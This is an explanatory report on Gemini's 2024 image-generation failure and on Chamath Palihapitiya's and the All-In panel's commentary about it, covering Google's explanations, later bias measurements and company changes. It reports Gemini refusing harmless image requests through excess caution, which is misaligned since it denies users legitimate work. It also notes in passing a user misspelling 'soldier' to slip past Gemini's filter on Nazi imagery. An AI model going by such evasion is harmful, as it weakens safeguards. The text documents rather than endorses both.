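# Chamath Palihapitiya on Google Gemini's 2024 image controversy and "woke AI"

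## What did Gemini's image generator do in February 2024, and why?

Chamath Palihapitiya is a technology investor who led Facebook's growth, platform and mobile teams before founding the investment company Social Capital, according to his biography on the All-In Podcast site. He co-hosts All-In, a weekly podcast, with Jason Calacanis, David Sacks and David Friedberg. The conference organiser RAISE Summit counts All-In among the top technology podcasts in the world in a promotional biography. On 23 February and 1 March 2024, the hosts discussed a failure of Google's Gemini chatbot, so a large audience heard Palihapitiya's opinion of it.

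Gemini is Google's name for both a family of AI models and the chatbot that runs on them. For about three weeks, the chatbot drew pictures of people on request, and it showed some historical figures as the wrong race or sex. Critics took the pictures as proof of "woke AI", their label for systems they think favour progressive views on race, sex and politics over accuracy. That claim is partly about motive, so judging it requires some knowledge of how the software worked.

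### Three weeks in February

Google launched the feature on 1 February 2024, when the chatbot was still called Bard. Google's launch announcement, *Bard's latest updates*, named Imagen 2 as the image model. It listed safeguards covering violence, sexual content and pictures of named people, and did not mention historical subjects. Google renamed Bard as Gemini on 8 February, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024).

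Complaints spread on X in the week of 19 February. A former Google employee wrote that it was "embarrassingly hard to get Google Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist", and posted results for requests such as "a Swedish woman". Other accounts then posted images of historical figures. In the most widely shared set, described by The Washington Post (2024), a request for a Founding Father of America had produced a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another darker-skinned man, all in colonial dress. The same account posted a Black woman as a Viking and an Indian woman as a pope. Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini's ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity* reported that another user asked for a German soldier of 1943, misspelling "soldier" to get past Gemini's block on Nazi images, and received what appeared to be Black, Asian and Indigenous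 soldiers in Nazi uniform.

Another complaint was that Gemini would not draw white people even when asked to. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* cited a report in the newsletter Stratechery that the chatbot seemed to refuse every request for a picture of white men. Gemini also refused some broader requests. The journalist Adi Robertson wrote in *Google apologizes for 'missing the mark' after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* about failing to get any picture of "an American president from the 1800s", and a colleague could not get one of Vikings.

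It is hard to say how common any of this was. Just before the feature was turned off, a reporter at The Washington Post asked for an engineer, a teacher, a handsome man and several other people, and Gemini drew white people. None of those requests specified a race or a period, so the results are little evidence about the history pictures or the refusals, but they disprove the broadest charge, that Gemini never drew white people. Robertson got almost exclusively white men for "the Founding Fathers" on 21 February, but her request for a US senator from the 1800s produced what appeared to be Black and Native American women, although no woman sat in the Senate until decades later.

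Google first apologised that same day, saying on X that it knew of "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions" and that showing a wide range of people was generally good but was "missing the mark here". *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported that the company paused all images of people on Thursday 22 February. Google gave a fuller explanation on Friday. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a memo quoted by Michigan Public (2024) that the bias was "completely unacceptable".

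Mobile World Live reported from a trade conference at the end of the month that Demis Hassabis, head of Google's main AI laboratory, DeepMind, expected a fix within weeks. Six months later, on 28 August 2024, Google's *New in Gemini* announced that images of people would return over the following days, generated by a new model, Imagen 3, and at first only for paying users writing in English.

### How a request becomes a picture

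A language model handles the conversation, and when the user asks for a picture, it writes a text prompt and passes it to an image model, Imagen 2. Imagen 2 is a diffusion model, trained to remove noise from captioned pictures. To make a new image, it starts with random noise and removes it step by step until the result fits the prompt. The user normally sees only the original request and the finished picture. A developer can intervene at several points in between, and what can go wrong depends heavily on which point they choose.

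The earliest place developers can intervene is the training data. An image model learns what a "doctor" or a "wedding" looks like from many captioned pictures, so developers can remove some pictures or add more of others. This is slow and expensive, and it can have unintended effects. When OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, filtered explicit pictures out of the training data for its DALL·E 2 image generator, it found that the model sometimes drew fewer women.

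Developers can also adjust a model after this first training. For chatbots, they usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compare answers and pick the better one, developers train a second model to predict the raters' choices, and they then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get high scores from the second model. Google lists human feedback among the stages of building Gemini. RLHF affects a chatbot's tone, helpfulness and refusals. If raters consistently mark down answers on sensitive subjects, the chatbot can learn to decline any request that resembles one about those subjects.

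Prompt rewriting happens later, when the language model expands or changes the user's request before the image model receives it. Much of this rewriting has nothing to do with race. When Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, asked DALL·E 3 to "generate a banana", the system expanded the prompt into a paragraph about a ripe, unpeeled banana on a white background, because detailed prompts make better pictures. In their tests, the same process also turned "a group of rich people" into "a diverse group of elegantly dressed people".

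The output filters come last. They check a finished picture for things like nudity or gore and block it if they find any. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, described a subtler use of this stage to The Washington Post, in which a system could draw ten pictures, rank those with darker-skinned people higher, and show the user only the top four.

### Why developers add diversity

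Image models tend to draw stereotypes when left uncorrected. In *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*, Phan cites a study in which DALL·E 2 produced white men 97% of the time for prompts like "CEO" or "director". A Washington Post investigation found that another generator, Stable Diffusion XL, drew only non-white people as recipients of social services, although 63% of American food stamp recipients were white.

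Google's own Imagen 2 had the same bias. *Imagen 3* (2024), the technical report on the later model, includes a comparison in which testers generated 100 images for each of 140 professions. Of the people Imagen 2 generated, 71% fell into the three lightest of ten skin tones, 0% fell into the two darkest, and only 30% looked female. With those defaults, a product used in most countries would have served many of its users badly.

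Mitchell argued for retraining on better data, which would address the cause, but a rule applied to each request costs far less. OpenAI had introduced such a rule in July 2022, adjusting DALL·E 2 whenever a prompt described a person, such as "firefighter", without giving a race or gender. Users then became twelve times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. But OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), published four months before Gemini's trouble, warned that automatically rewriting a prompt can change its meaning.

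### A German soldier in 1943

To see how that happens, take a simple rule: if a request involves a person and gives no race or sex, write several versions of it and add a different description to each. (This is an illustration, and Google has not published the wording of any such rule.)

For "someone walking a dog", the rule does what its designers want. The user gets an Asian woman, a Black man, a white man and so on, any of whom might plausibly be walking a dog. The rule also applies when a user types "a German soldier in 1943", because "German" is a nationality that doesn't explicitly specify race, and "soldier" doesn't specify sex. The image model might receive "a Black man as a German soldier in 1943", along with versions for an Asian woman and a white man. It then draws what the text describes, taking the uniform and helmet from the original words and the face from the added ones. An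 output filter that checks for gore or nudity finds neither and lets the pictures through.

No step in this chain checks the result against the historical record. The words "German" and "1943" in the request contained the information needed to avoid the mistake, but the rule did not use it. Without the rule, the image model would quite likely have got the soldier right, since its training pictures of that uniform would mostly show white men. Robertson's colleague used this prompt and got images of, apparently, a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman, which is about what one would expect if the added descriptions came at random from a list.

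However, this kind of rule should not change a request for "a white German soldier", because the user has already specified a race. If Gemini refused such requests, something other than this rule caused the refusals.

### What Google confirmed and what others inferred

Google's explanation describes two faults. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), the senior vice president responsible, wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people for requests such as football players or a dog walker. This tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Separately, the model had over time become far more cautious than Google intended, and it refused harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive. The first fault accounts for the soldiers and the popes, and the second for the refusals. Raghavan also wrote that Google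 had not wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any particular group.

Other people at Google gave compatible explanations. Jack Krawczyk, who led the Gemini product, had already written on X that historical contexts "have more nuance to them" and that the company would tune for them (Ars Technica, *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images*, 2024). He called this part of alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. Hassabis said that Google had applied a well-intended feature "too bluntly". Co-founder Sergey Brin blamed the failure mostly on a lack of thorough testing (Fortune, 2024).

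Raghavan's post mentions only "tuning", not prompt rewriting. Tuning could mean retraining the model or just editing the instructions around it, and OpenAI's system card uses the word for changes to its rewriting instructions. Google declined to answer questions from The Washington Post. Mitchell suggested prompt rewriting and the re-ranking of finished pictures as two possible causes. Ars Technica wrote that Gemini "seems to" insert terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary". It relied partly on a user who said he had persuaded the chatbot to describe how it worked, which is weak evidence because chatbots readily invent such descriptions. Platformer stated the rewriting as fact, while Phan wrote that outsiders did not know for certain, though the pictures gave "some pretty strong hints".

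There is better evidence than the chatbot's own account that something was adding text to users' prompts. Some users found that if they ended a request with "with a sign that says", the sign in the picture could show words they had never typed, which is hard to explain otherwise. The figures for Imagen 2 also suggest added text, because a model that by itself drew mostly light-skinned men is unlikely to have produced Black and Asian Wehrmacht soldiers without it. However, the version inside Gemini may have differed from the one Google measured.

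*Google's Culture of Fear*, for which Solana interviewed unnamed Google employees, gives the most detailed account. According to Solana, Gemini sent each picture request to a smaller language model used only to rewrite it for diversity, so that "show me an auto mechanic" became a set of prompts for mechanics of different races and sexes. Developers had trained that model on examples from a third model, which was given several pages of diversity instructions. He also describes safety checks before and after each image was generated. Prompt rewriting looks very likely because the outline fits the other evidence well, but the three-model design rests on anonymous sources in an article openly hostile to Google's management, and Google has not confirmed it.

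### Whether it could have gone better

Dave Willner, who had recently run trust and safety at OpenAI, where he oversaw the writing and enforcement of rules on harmful content, thought the aim was reasonable but the execution was poor. He told Platformer that the intervention "wasn't exactly elegant". A good system would have to depict history accurately and also show a present in which not every chief executive is a white man. He thought the problem could be solved with a lot of work, and guessed that the people working on it at Google had lacked the resources to do it properly in the time available. Willner was judging from outside Google, but Brin's remark about testing supports his view.

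Later research suggests he was right that the problem was solvable. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, recorded the race or sex of the people in 756 groups from real historical events. They then asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion to draw the groups with and without an added request for diversity. They could not test Gemini because Google had switched off its images of people. For DALL·E 3, the added request cut the accuracy score for the main racial group in a picture from 77% to about 72%, and the score for which groups appeared at all from 65% to about 56%. When the researchers had a language model look up the event on Wikipedia and add what it found to the prompt, both scores rose above their original levels, to at least 78% and 69%, with the request for diversity still included.

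So a check on historical context can fix much of the problem without retraining the image model. Google tested for this fault before it brought back images of people. According to *Imagen 3*, testers tried to provoke historical inaccuracies and checked requests for groups whose make-up is defined by history or culture, and the model handled those requests as users would expect. The original tilt was smaller but still present. Across the 140 professions, 59% of Imagen 3's people had the lightest skin tones, and 36% looked female.

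## Did Palihapitiya show that ideology had shaped Google's AI?

Palihapitiya did not show that ideology had shaped Google's AI. The argument that staff politics had shaped Gemini recurred in both episodes of All-In, but David Sacks was the host who clearly made it. The remarks that clearly come from Palihapitiya are about accuracy. In episode 167 he imagined Google presenting itself as "the truth tellers in this new world of AI", according to All-In Predictions' *E167* (2025), a machine-written page that quotes and scores the hosts' forecasts. He thought Google would be "a $10 trillion company" if people could trust it while every other system made things up. To get there, he wanted Google to spend heavily on licensed training data.

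This sets a standard for Gemini without explaining why Gemini fell short of it. Developers do not intend their chatbots to invent court cases. Better training data might well reduce such inventions, but it would have done little about Gemini's images of German soldiers from 1943, which very probably came from words that Google's software had added on purpose.

### Claims without a named speaker

Published summaries of the two episodes do not show that Palihapitiya made the stronger claim often credited to him, that Google's trust and safety staff had put their own politics into the model. The All-In Podcast's own notes list "AI safety team's power" among the topics of episode 168, so the hosts discussed it. Summify's *E168* outlines the argument that a vocal minority concerned with "responsible AI" and with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) could dictate what Google built, and that engineers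 kept quiet for fear of being labelled. NotesCast's *E168* (2024) adds that this group could overrule the people in charge of products. Neither summary names the host who made these claims.

The sharpest lines from episode 167 also appear without speakers' names on TubeGraph, a site with time-stamped video summaries. One is that AI "safety" once meant preventing dangerous superintelligence and had come to mean "protecting users from seeing the truth". Another is that Gemini's output reflected the "biases of the people who created it". Shortform (2024), a summary service that does identify speakers, attributes the worry about the ideology behind Gemini's training to Sacks and the complaint about its evasive answers to Jason Calacanis. Palihapitiya may have agreed with all of this, but that would not mean he made the argument himself.

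### What the panel argued

Much of the discussion in episode 167 was about Google's published AI principles. According to TubeGraph, the criticism was that aims such as being "socially beneficial" and avoiding bias were vague and "political", so the AI team's preferences could be "smuggled in", and that accuracy and truth should have come first.

The complaint about vagueness is fair. "Socially beneficial" has no agreed meaning, so somebody at Google has to decide what counts, and Google acknowledged in its principle on bias that telling fair bias from unfair bias is not always simple. But the principles in force in 2024 also called for accurate information and listed political belief, alongside race and gender, among the characteristics on which AI should not treat people unjustly. A progressive employee could have read personal preferences into that text, and a conservative one could have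 cited it against Gemini's refusals to draw white people. The wording left room for staff preferences, but it is not evidence of whose preferences shaped Gemini.

David Friedberg's argument was less political. He said that Google was moving from retrieving information to interpreting it. A search engine lists pages for the user to choose from, while a chatbot combines what it has learned into a single answer, so its developer has to make editorial decisions that a search engine can partly avoid. The panel's example was a question about IQ tests by race. Google Search returned data with disclaimers, while Gemini declined to answer, citing stereotypes or bias in the tests.

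ChatGPT also declined, which weakens the case for blaming Google's culture in particular. The staff of both companies may have shared the same politics, but it seems at least as likely that both companies feared bad press. Search isn't neutral either, because ranking results also involves judgement, though users can scroll past the top results.

Friedberg proposed letting users choose how much filtering they wanted. He predicted that people would otherwise leave after seeing an output they disliked. That has not happened on any large scale. All-In Predictions puts the Gemini app at around 650 million monthly users by the third quarter of 2025, with Google still setting its rules on political and harmful content centrally.

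### From staff politics to Gemini's pictures

The panel's case holds only if Google's staff lean one way politically, the company's rules reflect that lean, and those rules caused Gemini's faults.

Most of the evidence about staff consists of personal accounts. The notes to episode 168 link to a post by Shaun Maguire, an investor who used to work at Google's investment arm, Google Ventures. Summify's summary refers to a promotion that diversity quotas had affected, and to an engineer whom Google fired after he complained of political bias. Solana's interviews with unnamed employees are consistent with these accounts. Together they make it believable that someone who saw a Black Wehrmacht soldier during testing would have said nothing. But people with a grievance are more likely to speak up, and a dispute over a promotion is weak evidence of how Google instructed an image model. The former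 employee whose post set off the complaints in February described only what Gemini produced, which any user could check.

There is better evidence that Google's values shaped the rules, because the company admitted tuning Gemini to show a range of people. It is harder to say whether that amounts to ideology, because a company with customers in most countries also has a commercial reason to correct an image model that mostly draws light-skinned men. Still, Google could have matched the people in a picture to the place and period in the request, or asked the user, so adding variety by default was a choice about values, even if commercial motives alone might have led to the same choice.

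The pictures themselves are weak evidence of a political aim. According to NotesCast, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose post the hosts discussed in episode 168, suggested that Google had programmed the bias intentionally. He is probably right that Google wrote the rule deliberately, but probably wrong that it intended the results, because it is hard to think of a progressive cause that gains from Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi uniform. A poorly tested rule explains the pictures much better. Pichai's memo to staff, the subject of Hetzner (2024), *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias*, accepted that Gemini had shown bias, but this admission concerned its output, not anyone's motive.

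The refusals support the panel's case better. The diversity rule does not explain them, and general caution should block requests for every race about equally. If Gemini refused requests for white subjects more often than others, it had probably been trained on examples or ratings that treated those requests as risky. Progressive staff might have trained it that way out of conviction.

Staff's fear of bad publicity might also explain Gemini's behaviour. In 2015 Google Photos labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas, and the company had good reason to dread another such story. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, considered timidity as an explanation. If Google expected more damage from one side's anger than from the other's, fear would produce the same lopsided refusals as political conviction. Google has not published the instructions to raters, the test reports or the messages between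 teams, which could distinguish the two explanations. On the public evidence, a crude fix and poor testing account for the historical pictures, and caution accounts for most of the refusals. Staff politics may help to explain why nobody stopped the launch.

### What later tests measured

In episode 167, Sacks said he expected Google to keep the underlying ideology and "dial down the bias to be less obvious". Later research can partly check this forecast. All-In Predictions scored two wordings of it, and judged one right and the other ambiguous. The inconsistency is understandable, because a test that finds a lean supports Sacks, but he can also explain a test that finds none by saying the lean has become harder to see.

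The measurements the page collects conflict. A comparison from July 2024, five months after the image failure, found Gemini's political answers more centrist overall than several competitors' answers. Research in 2025 that tested models in different languages found a clear left-wing tendency in Gemini, often stronger than ChatGPT's. A Stanford study from the same year measured slant as perceived by users. All-In Predictions groups it with other audits that found Gemini leaned left, though often less than some rivals, and that suitable prompts brought it closer to neutral.

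In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, measured the political even-handedness of AI models. It gave each model paired requests from opposing political sides, such as one for an essay defending a policy and one for an essay attacking it, and compared how well the model helped with each. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, the highest of any model tested.

These results can all be correct. A chatbot might do well on Anthropic's test by writing equally good essays for both sides, yet still lean left when asked an open question about taxes. Users' perceptions are a separate matter because they depend on who is reading. None of these tests covered pictures, and the later ones used newer models than the one that failed in February 2024, so they are poor evidence about that failure. The 97% score, however, counts against the idea that Google's staff were still determined to favour one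 side in 2025.

Even a large and consistent slant would not show that anyone had intended it. A language model first learns from an enormous amount of text, and if most of the writing on a subject comes from one side, the model's default answer will tend to come from that side. Human raters can then strengthen the lean. Suppose raters compare two equally good answers about gun control, one of which leans slightly left, and 60% of the raters prefer that one. In the usual form of RLHF, the model that predicts their choices scores the left-leaning answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training then multiplies the odds of that answer over the other by e^(0.41/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the chatbot's earlier behaviour.

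With β at 0.1, a chatbot that used to give the two answers equally often would end up giving the left-leaning one about 98% of the time. These figures are made up, and real training also shapes the model toward many other goals. Still, a mild preference among raters can become a strong lean in the product that nobody asked for. A developer that measures the lean and leaves it in place has chosen to keep it, but that is different from having put it there.

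In a March 2026 post, Palihapitiya wrote that a company relying on one model absorbs its maker's "institutional biases". This criticism is much easier to defend than the panel's 2024 case because it does not depend on anyone's motives. A developer's choice of data, its guidelines for raters and its fear of headlines can all bias a model, whatever its employees believe. The criticism fits less well with his hopes for Google in episode 167. A business that had taken his advice then, and trusted Google to tell it the truth while everyone else hallucinated, would have been relying on a single maker, which he now warns against.

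## What did Palihapitiya want Google's leaders to change, and what did Google do?

According to All-In Predictions, Palihapitiya wanted Google to spend tens of billions of dollars a year licensing training data so that it would become the AI company people trust. Google has licensed data since then, but for a tiny fraction of that sum. It has not made the deep cuts that he said in 2022 would make its share price soar, yet its value has more than doubled.

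### What tens of billions of dollars would buy

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of about $307 billion and an operating profit of about $84 billion for 2023. Paying $20 billion a year for data would have used nearly a quarter of that profit, and paying $50 billion would have used about 60%. Google already spent a similar amount, about $51 billion a year, on "traffic acquisition costs" (TAC), its payments to companies such as Apple for sending it searches and to websites that carry its advertisements. According to Summify, the hosts called data licensing "TAC 2.0" in episode 168 because Google would be paying for data as it already paid for traffic.

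The sellers were asking for much less, though. Google's deal with the discussion site Reddit, which became public the day before episode 167, reportedly cost $60 million a year. At that price, $20 billion would have paid for more than 300 such deals for a year. All-In Predictions (2025) puts The New York Times's later contract with Amazon at $20–25 million a year. Google probably could not have spent tens of billions at those prices unless it had paid extra to keep the data from its rivals.

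David Friedberg argued in episode 167 that the open internet already held enough data to stop one company from gaining a monopoly on information by paying for content. He has been right so far. Reddit's deal with Google was not exclusive, and Reddit later sold access to OpenAI as well. Licensing the same archives as its competitors may improve a company's answers, but the company will struggle to be the only one that people trust.

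It's also unclear how much the money would have improved accuracy. A model trained on excellent text still generates answers by predicting likely words, so it can still produce false information. Accuracy would probably improve more if the chatbot searched a licensed archive when a user asked a question and linked to what it found. That would require access to good archives, but it would cost far less than $20 billion.

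Palihapitiya did better with a more modest forecast. In March 2024 he said that people who ran websites or apps with unusual data would soon be able to license it for extra income. All-In Predictions (2025) judged this right, with good reason. Reddit told investors that its AI contracts were worth about $203 million in total, OpenAI agreed to pay the newspaper group News Corp more than $250 million over five years, and brokers now sell small specialised collections for their owners. Using data without permission has also become expensive. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement over pirated training data, which the hosts discussed in July 2026, according to StationLM's *The Fight Over Open Source AI, Anthropic's $1.5B Payout, NYC Socialists* (2026).

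### Pichai, layoffs and HR

In Episode 168, the hosts discussed at length whether Sundar Pichai should lose his job, how much power Google's AI safety team had, and whether the company would lay people off. Published summaries do not include Palihapitiya's answer to any of these questions. They mention a suggestion that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, might have to step in, but do not attribute it to a particular host.

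All-In Podcast Summary, a site that condenses the episodes, attributes only one view on management to Palihapitiya, and it concerns human resources. He said his own companies had no HR departments. He used outside law firms for serious problems, let employees design their own benefits and left hiring to managers, and he wanted the companies to concentrate on performance. A milder suggestion from the episode, with no named speaker, was to keep HR for administrative work such as payroll and onboarding.

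His arrangement makes sense for a small company, where a manager knows everyone and an HR department is mostly an expense. Google had more than 180,000 employees in many countries. Without common rules, two managers could easily pay different salaries for the same job, and someone with a complaint about a manager would have to take it to a law firm the company pays. The proposal also had little connection to Gemini, because HR staff do not write the instructions for an image model. Abolishing the department would have helped only if its influence over promotions and discipline had frightened engineers out of reporting the fault.

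Friedberg thought investors cared less about DEI than about whether Google could compete in AI. Alphabet's shares had fallen about 5% in a week, wiping roughly $85 billion off a market value of about $1.7 trillion. They traded at only 17 times the earnings analysts expected for 2025, a lower multiple than those of other big technology companies, even though Google's main businesses were growing. The low multiple supports Friedberg's view, because embarrassing pictures alone would not have cost Google much advertising revenue, but a chatbot that drew people away from search could have. The fall in the shares could reflect either worry, though, because a botched launch gave investors a reason to doubt both Google's culture and its ability to compete.

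### The case for cutting costs

Palihapitiya was interested in Google's costs before Gemini existed. In November 2022 TCI, an investment fund with a large stake in Alphabet, published a letter urging the company to become about 20% more efficient, mainly by restraining hiring and pay. On All-In, Palihapitiya said the shares would rise 35% overnight if Alphabet made about half the proposed cut and 65% if it made all of it, according to All-In Predictions (2025).

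Those numbers are fairly plausible. Alphabet made an operating profit of about $75 billion in 2022, after costs of about $208 billion. Cutting all its costs by 20% would have raised profit by about $42 billion, or 56%. The share price would have risen by the same percentage if investors had kept paying the same multiple of earnings.

However, that calculation assumes that the savings last, revenue does not fall, and investors believe this on the first day. It also applies the 20% to every cost, but much of Alphabet's spending went on traffic payments and data centres, which layoffs would not reduce. To save $42 billion from staff alone, Alphabet would have had to cut far more than a fifth of its wage bill.

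Layoffs at Alphabet soon afterwards provided a small test of his figures. In January 2023 the company announced that it would lay off about 12,000 people, roughly 6% of its workforce, and its shares rose about 4% that day. In proportion to his figures, a cut of that size should have lifted them by nearly 20%. This is only weak evidence against him, because investors had probably expected some layoffs already, which would make the reaction smaller. Still, Alphabet's shares have made no jump like 35% in recent years. Their largest one-day gain in the three years to late 2025 was about 9.7%.

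### What Google changed

Pichai sent his memo to staff on 27 February 2024, four days after episode 167. Albergotti (2024) first reported it in Semafor, and Google confirmed to Hetzner that it was genuine. Besides admitting bias, Pichai called the company's mission to organise the world's information "sacrosanct". He promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing. A summary of episode 168 by Recall, an app that condenses videos, mentions layoffs and the end of Google's DEI group as possible changes, but Pichai promised neither in the memo.

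The clearest structural change came in April 2024, when Pichai moved Google's responsible AI researchers into DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models. The Gemini app team followed in October, when Prabhakar Raghavan, who had written the public explanation of the image failure, also stopped running search and advertising to become chief technologist. The moves into DeepMind brought the people who study a model's risks closer to the people who build it, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether the responsible AI group gained or lost influence as a result.

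Google was willing to pay heavily for talent. Varnham O'Regan and Woo reported in *Google’s $2.7 Billion AI Hire Tests Company’s Speech Limits With Inflammatory Posts* that it paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, an AI pioneer who had left the company. Shazeer then argued with colleagues on internal forums about transgender identity and the war in Gaza, and Google deleted some of his posts. His case seems inconsistent with the idea that nobody at Google dares to disagree, though he had less to fear than most employees because Google had paid so much to rehire him.

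In February 2025, Google told staff that it was dropping its DEI targets for hiring more people from under-represented groups. It cited court decisions and President Trump's executive orders, which affected it as a federal contractor. The hosts of All-In would have welcomed the decision, but the timing and the stated reasons suggest that politics in Washington influenced it more than the Gemini controversy did.

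Google made some targeted layoffs after 2023 but hired elsewhere. Alphabet's annual reports show that its workforce grew slightly, from about 182,500 employees at the end of 2023 to about 183,300 a year later. Pichai kept his job, and in May 2025 Friedberg interviewed him at Google's headquarters for All-In (transcribed in Speak's *Sundar Pichai, CEO of Alphabet*).

That same month, Palihapitiya returned to Google's strategy, saying the company should push harder to make Gemini its main interface, according to TubeGraph. This is difficult for Google because it earns most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answers directly gives people less reason to click on them. Google moved more gradually, putting AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, at the top of ordinary search results. These already had more than 1.5 billion monthly users in early 2025.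 Search advertising revenue kept growing at roughly 10–15% a year, so the gradual approach does not seem to have cost Google much.

### Recovery without the cuts

By November 2025 Alphabet was worth $3.8–3.9 trillion, more than twice its value during the Gemini affair. In May 2026 Fortune carried a Bloomberg report that AI had put Alphabet on course to become the world's biggest company, and in July The Information reported that its cloud revenue had risen 82%.

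Google met almost none of Palihapitiya's conditions. There is no sign that it pays tens of billions a year for training data, and it markets its AI as "responsible" and "for everyone" more than as truthful. It did spend on the scale he had in mind, but on data centres and chips. Alphabet's capital expenditure reached about $91 billion in 2025. All-In Predictions rates his $10 trillion forecast as inconclusive, which is fair because he gave no date and Google never tried the plan.

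The recovery in Alphabet's shares is good evidence that Google did not need deep cuts to regain investors' confidence. With those cuts, Alphabet might be worth even more today, or it might have lost researchers it turned out to need. The recovery also doesn't prove that Pichai managed the crisis well, because an AI boom lifted many technology shares over the same period. Friedberg's reading fits what happened best. Investors had worried about whether Google could compete, and the shares recovered as it became clear that it could, while its workforce stayed about the same size. In 2025 Google still had about 90% of the world's search traffic.

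### Groq and the value of models

Palihapitiya also had money at stake in the AI market as an investor in Groq, whose chips, called language processing units, run finished AI models very quickly. Notes published by All-In (2024) show that episode 167 included about 22 minutes on Groq immediately before the discussion of Google. Palihapitiya said in that episode that Groq had "a lot of market cap" to gain if it could make its chips at scale. Episode 168 opened with an update on the company, whose waiting list had tripled in a week to almost 10,000 developers.

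Investors valued Groq at about $1.1 billion in 2021, $2.8 billion in August 2024 and $6.9 billion in September 2025. In March 2024 Palihapitiya's investment firm, Social Capital, dismissed two partners without publicly giving its reasons. Fortune (2024) cited a Financial Times report that the matter involved Groq. A spokesman for one of the partners called his dismissal unfair and said the firm's leadership had approved the investment in question and taken part in it.

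Palihapitiya's Groq holding matters most for his February 2024 forecast that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would "crush the value of models to zero". He reasoned that once a free model is good enough, nobody can charge much for a rival. The profits would then go to owners of proprietary data and to "picks and shovels" suppliers, meaning companies that sell the equipment everyone needs. Groq was one of those suppliers, so he stood to gain if customers and investors believed him. That is a reason to check the forecast carefully, though he may well have bought into Groq because he already believed it.

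His financial interest has less bearing on his advice to Google. If Google had become the most trusted AI company, customers would have had less reason to choose the open models that Groq ran. The advice fits his theory that data would hold its value. But under that theory, Reddit and the newspapers would probably have kept much of the gain from any licensing spree, because they owned the data and Google would have been their customer.

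So far the forecast about models looks badly wrong on revenue. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $10 billion in mid-2025. By May 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached about $80 billion, according to StationLM's *Elon's Anthropic Deal, The Next AI Monopoly?*. All-In Predictions (2025) cites research in which open models accounted for about 20% of usage but only 4% of revenue. By then open models were close to the best closed models in quality and cost seven or eight times less to use, so he was largely right about the technology. He seems to have underestimated how much businesses would pay for the strongest model, for help with legal compliance, and to avoid the trouble of switching.

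The part of the forecast about suppliers has held up much better. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips for training and running AI, took in $22.1 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2024 and about $57 billion in one quarter of late 2025. The model developers also pass much of their revenue on to chip makers and cloud companies, so $80 billion in sales is a poor guide to how much profit they will eventually keep. Palihapitiya set no deadline for the models' value to fall to zero, and prices could still collapse, but more than two years later the leading models are worth far more than they were.

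## Should government act against political bias in AI?

If customers abandon a biased chatbot, government has little reason to step in. Part of this argument came up in episode 167, where, according to Recall's summary, a host said open-source models might gain users as people looked for alternatives to biased ones. The summary does not name the host. It also wrongly describes Groq as a biotech company with a new cancer treatment, so it is poor evidence of anyone's exact words. Palihapitiya's own forecast about open models that month was about their effect on prices. He did argue in June 2026 that regulation would favour large companies, but he was talking about safety controls.

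Gemini's pictures are a good example of publicity and competition working. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people within days of the first complaints, without a regulator telling it to. But anyone could see what was wrong with a picture of a Black Wehrmacht soldier. Most users will not notice if a chatbot summarises a tax bill in slightly unfavourable terms, because they never see how a rival would have summarised it.

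Competition won't necessarily produce neutral products. One company could do well with a progressive chatbot and another with a conservative one. That may be fine for private users, but a benefits office serves people of every party, and they cannot choose which chatbot it uses.

### From the podcast to the White House

Sacks is the clearest link between All-In and US policy on AI bias. Goldman (2025), in *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan*, reports that he became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency and produced the administration's AI Action Plan with Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser. The plan made more than 90 recommendations, including keeping the language models that government uses free of ideological bias on subjects such as diversity and climate change.

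The administration presented the plan on 23 July 2025 at a Washington event hosted by All-In and the Hill and Valley Forum, a group of legislators and technology investors. Sacks shared the stage with his co-hosts. TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* reported that Trump announced three executive orders at the event, including one on political bias in the AI that federal agencies buy. He said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

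All-In discussed Google again that May, but the advice credited to Palihapitiya then was about making Gemini the company's main interface. An October 2025 episode came closer to the question of regulation. Its notes, published in Speak AI's *NBA Gambling Scandal, Tesla Trillion Dollar Vote, Billionaire Tax, Amazon Robots*, list a newspaper story about Gemini's pictures next to guides to California's and Illinois's rules on algorithmic discrimination. The notes do not give the hosts' argument, but it may have been that a company liable when its model's results differ by race has a reason to adjust those results by race, which is roughly what Google did with its pictures.

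None of this coverage includes Palihapitiya's view of the order or of government tests of AI neutrality. Goldman quoted Sacks and Friedberg from the July event but not him. Axios (2026) described him as a Trump supporter whose opinions carry weight in the White House, but neither that nor his sharing a stage with Sacks shows that he supports this order.

### What the order covers

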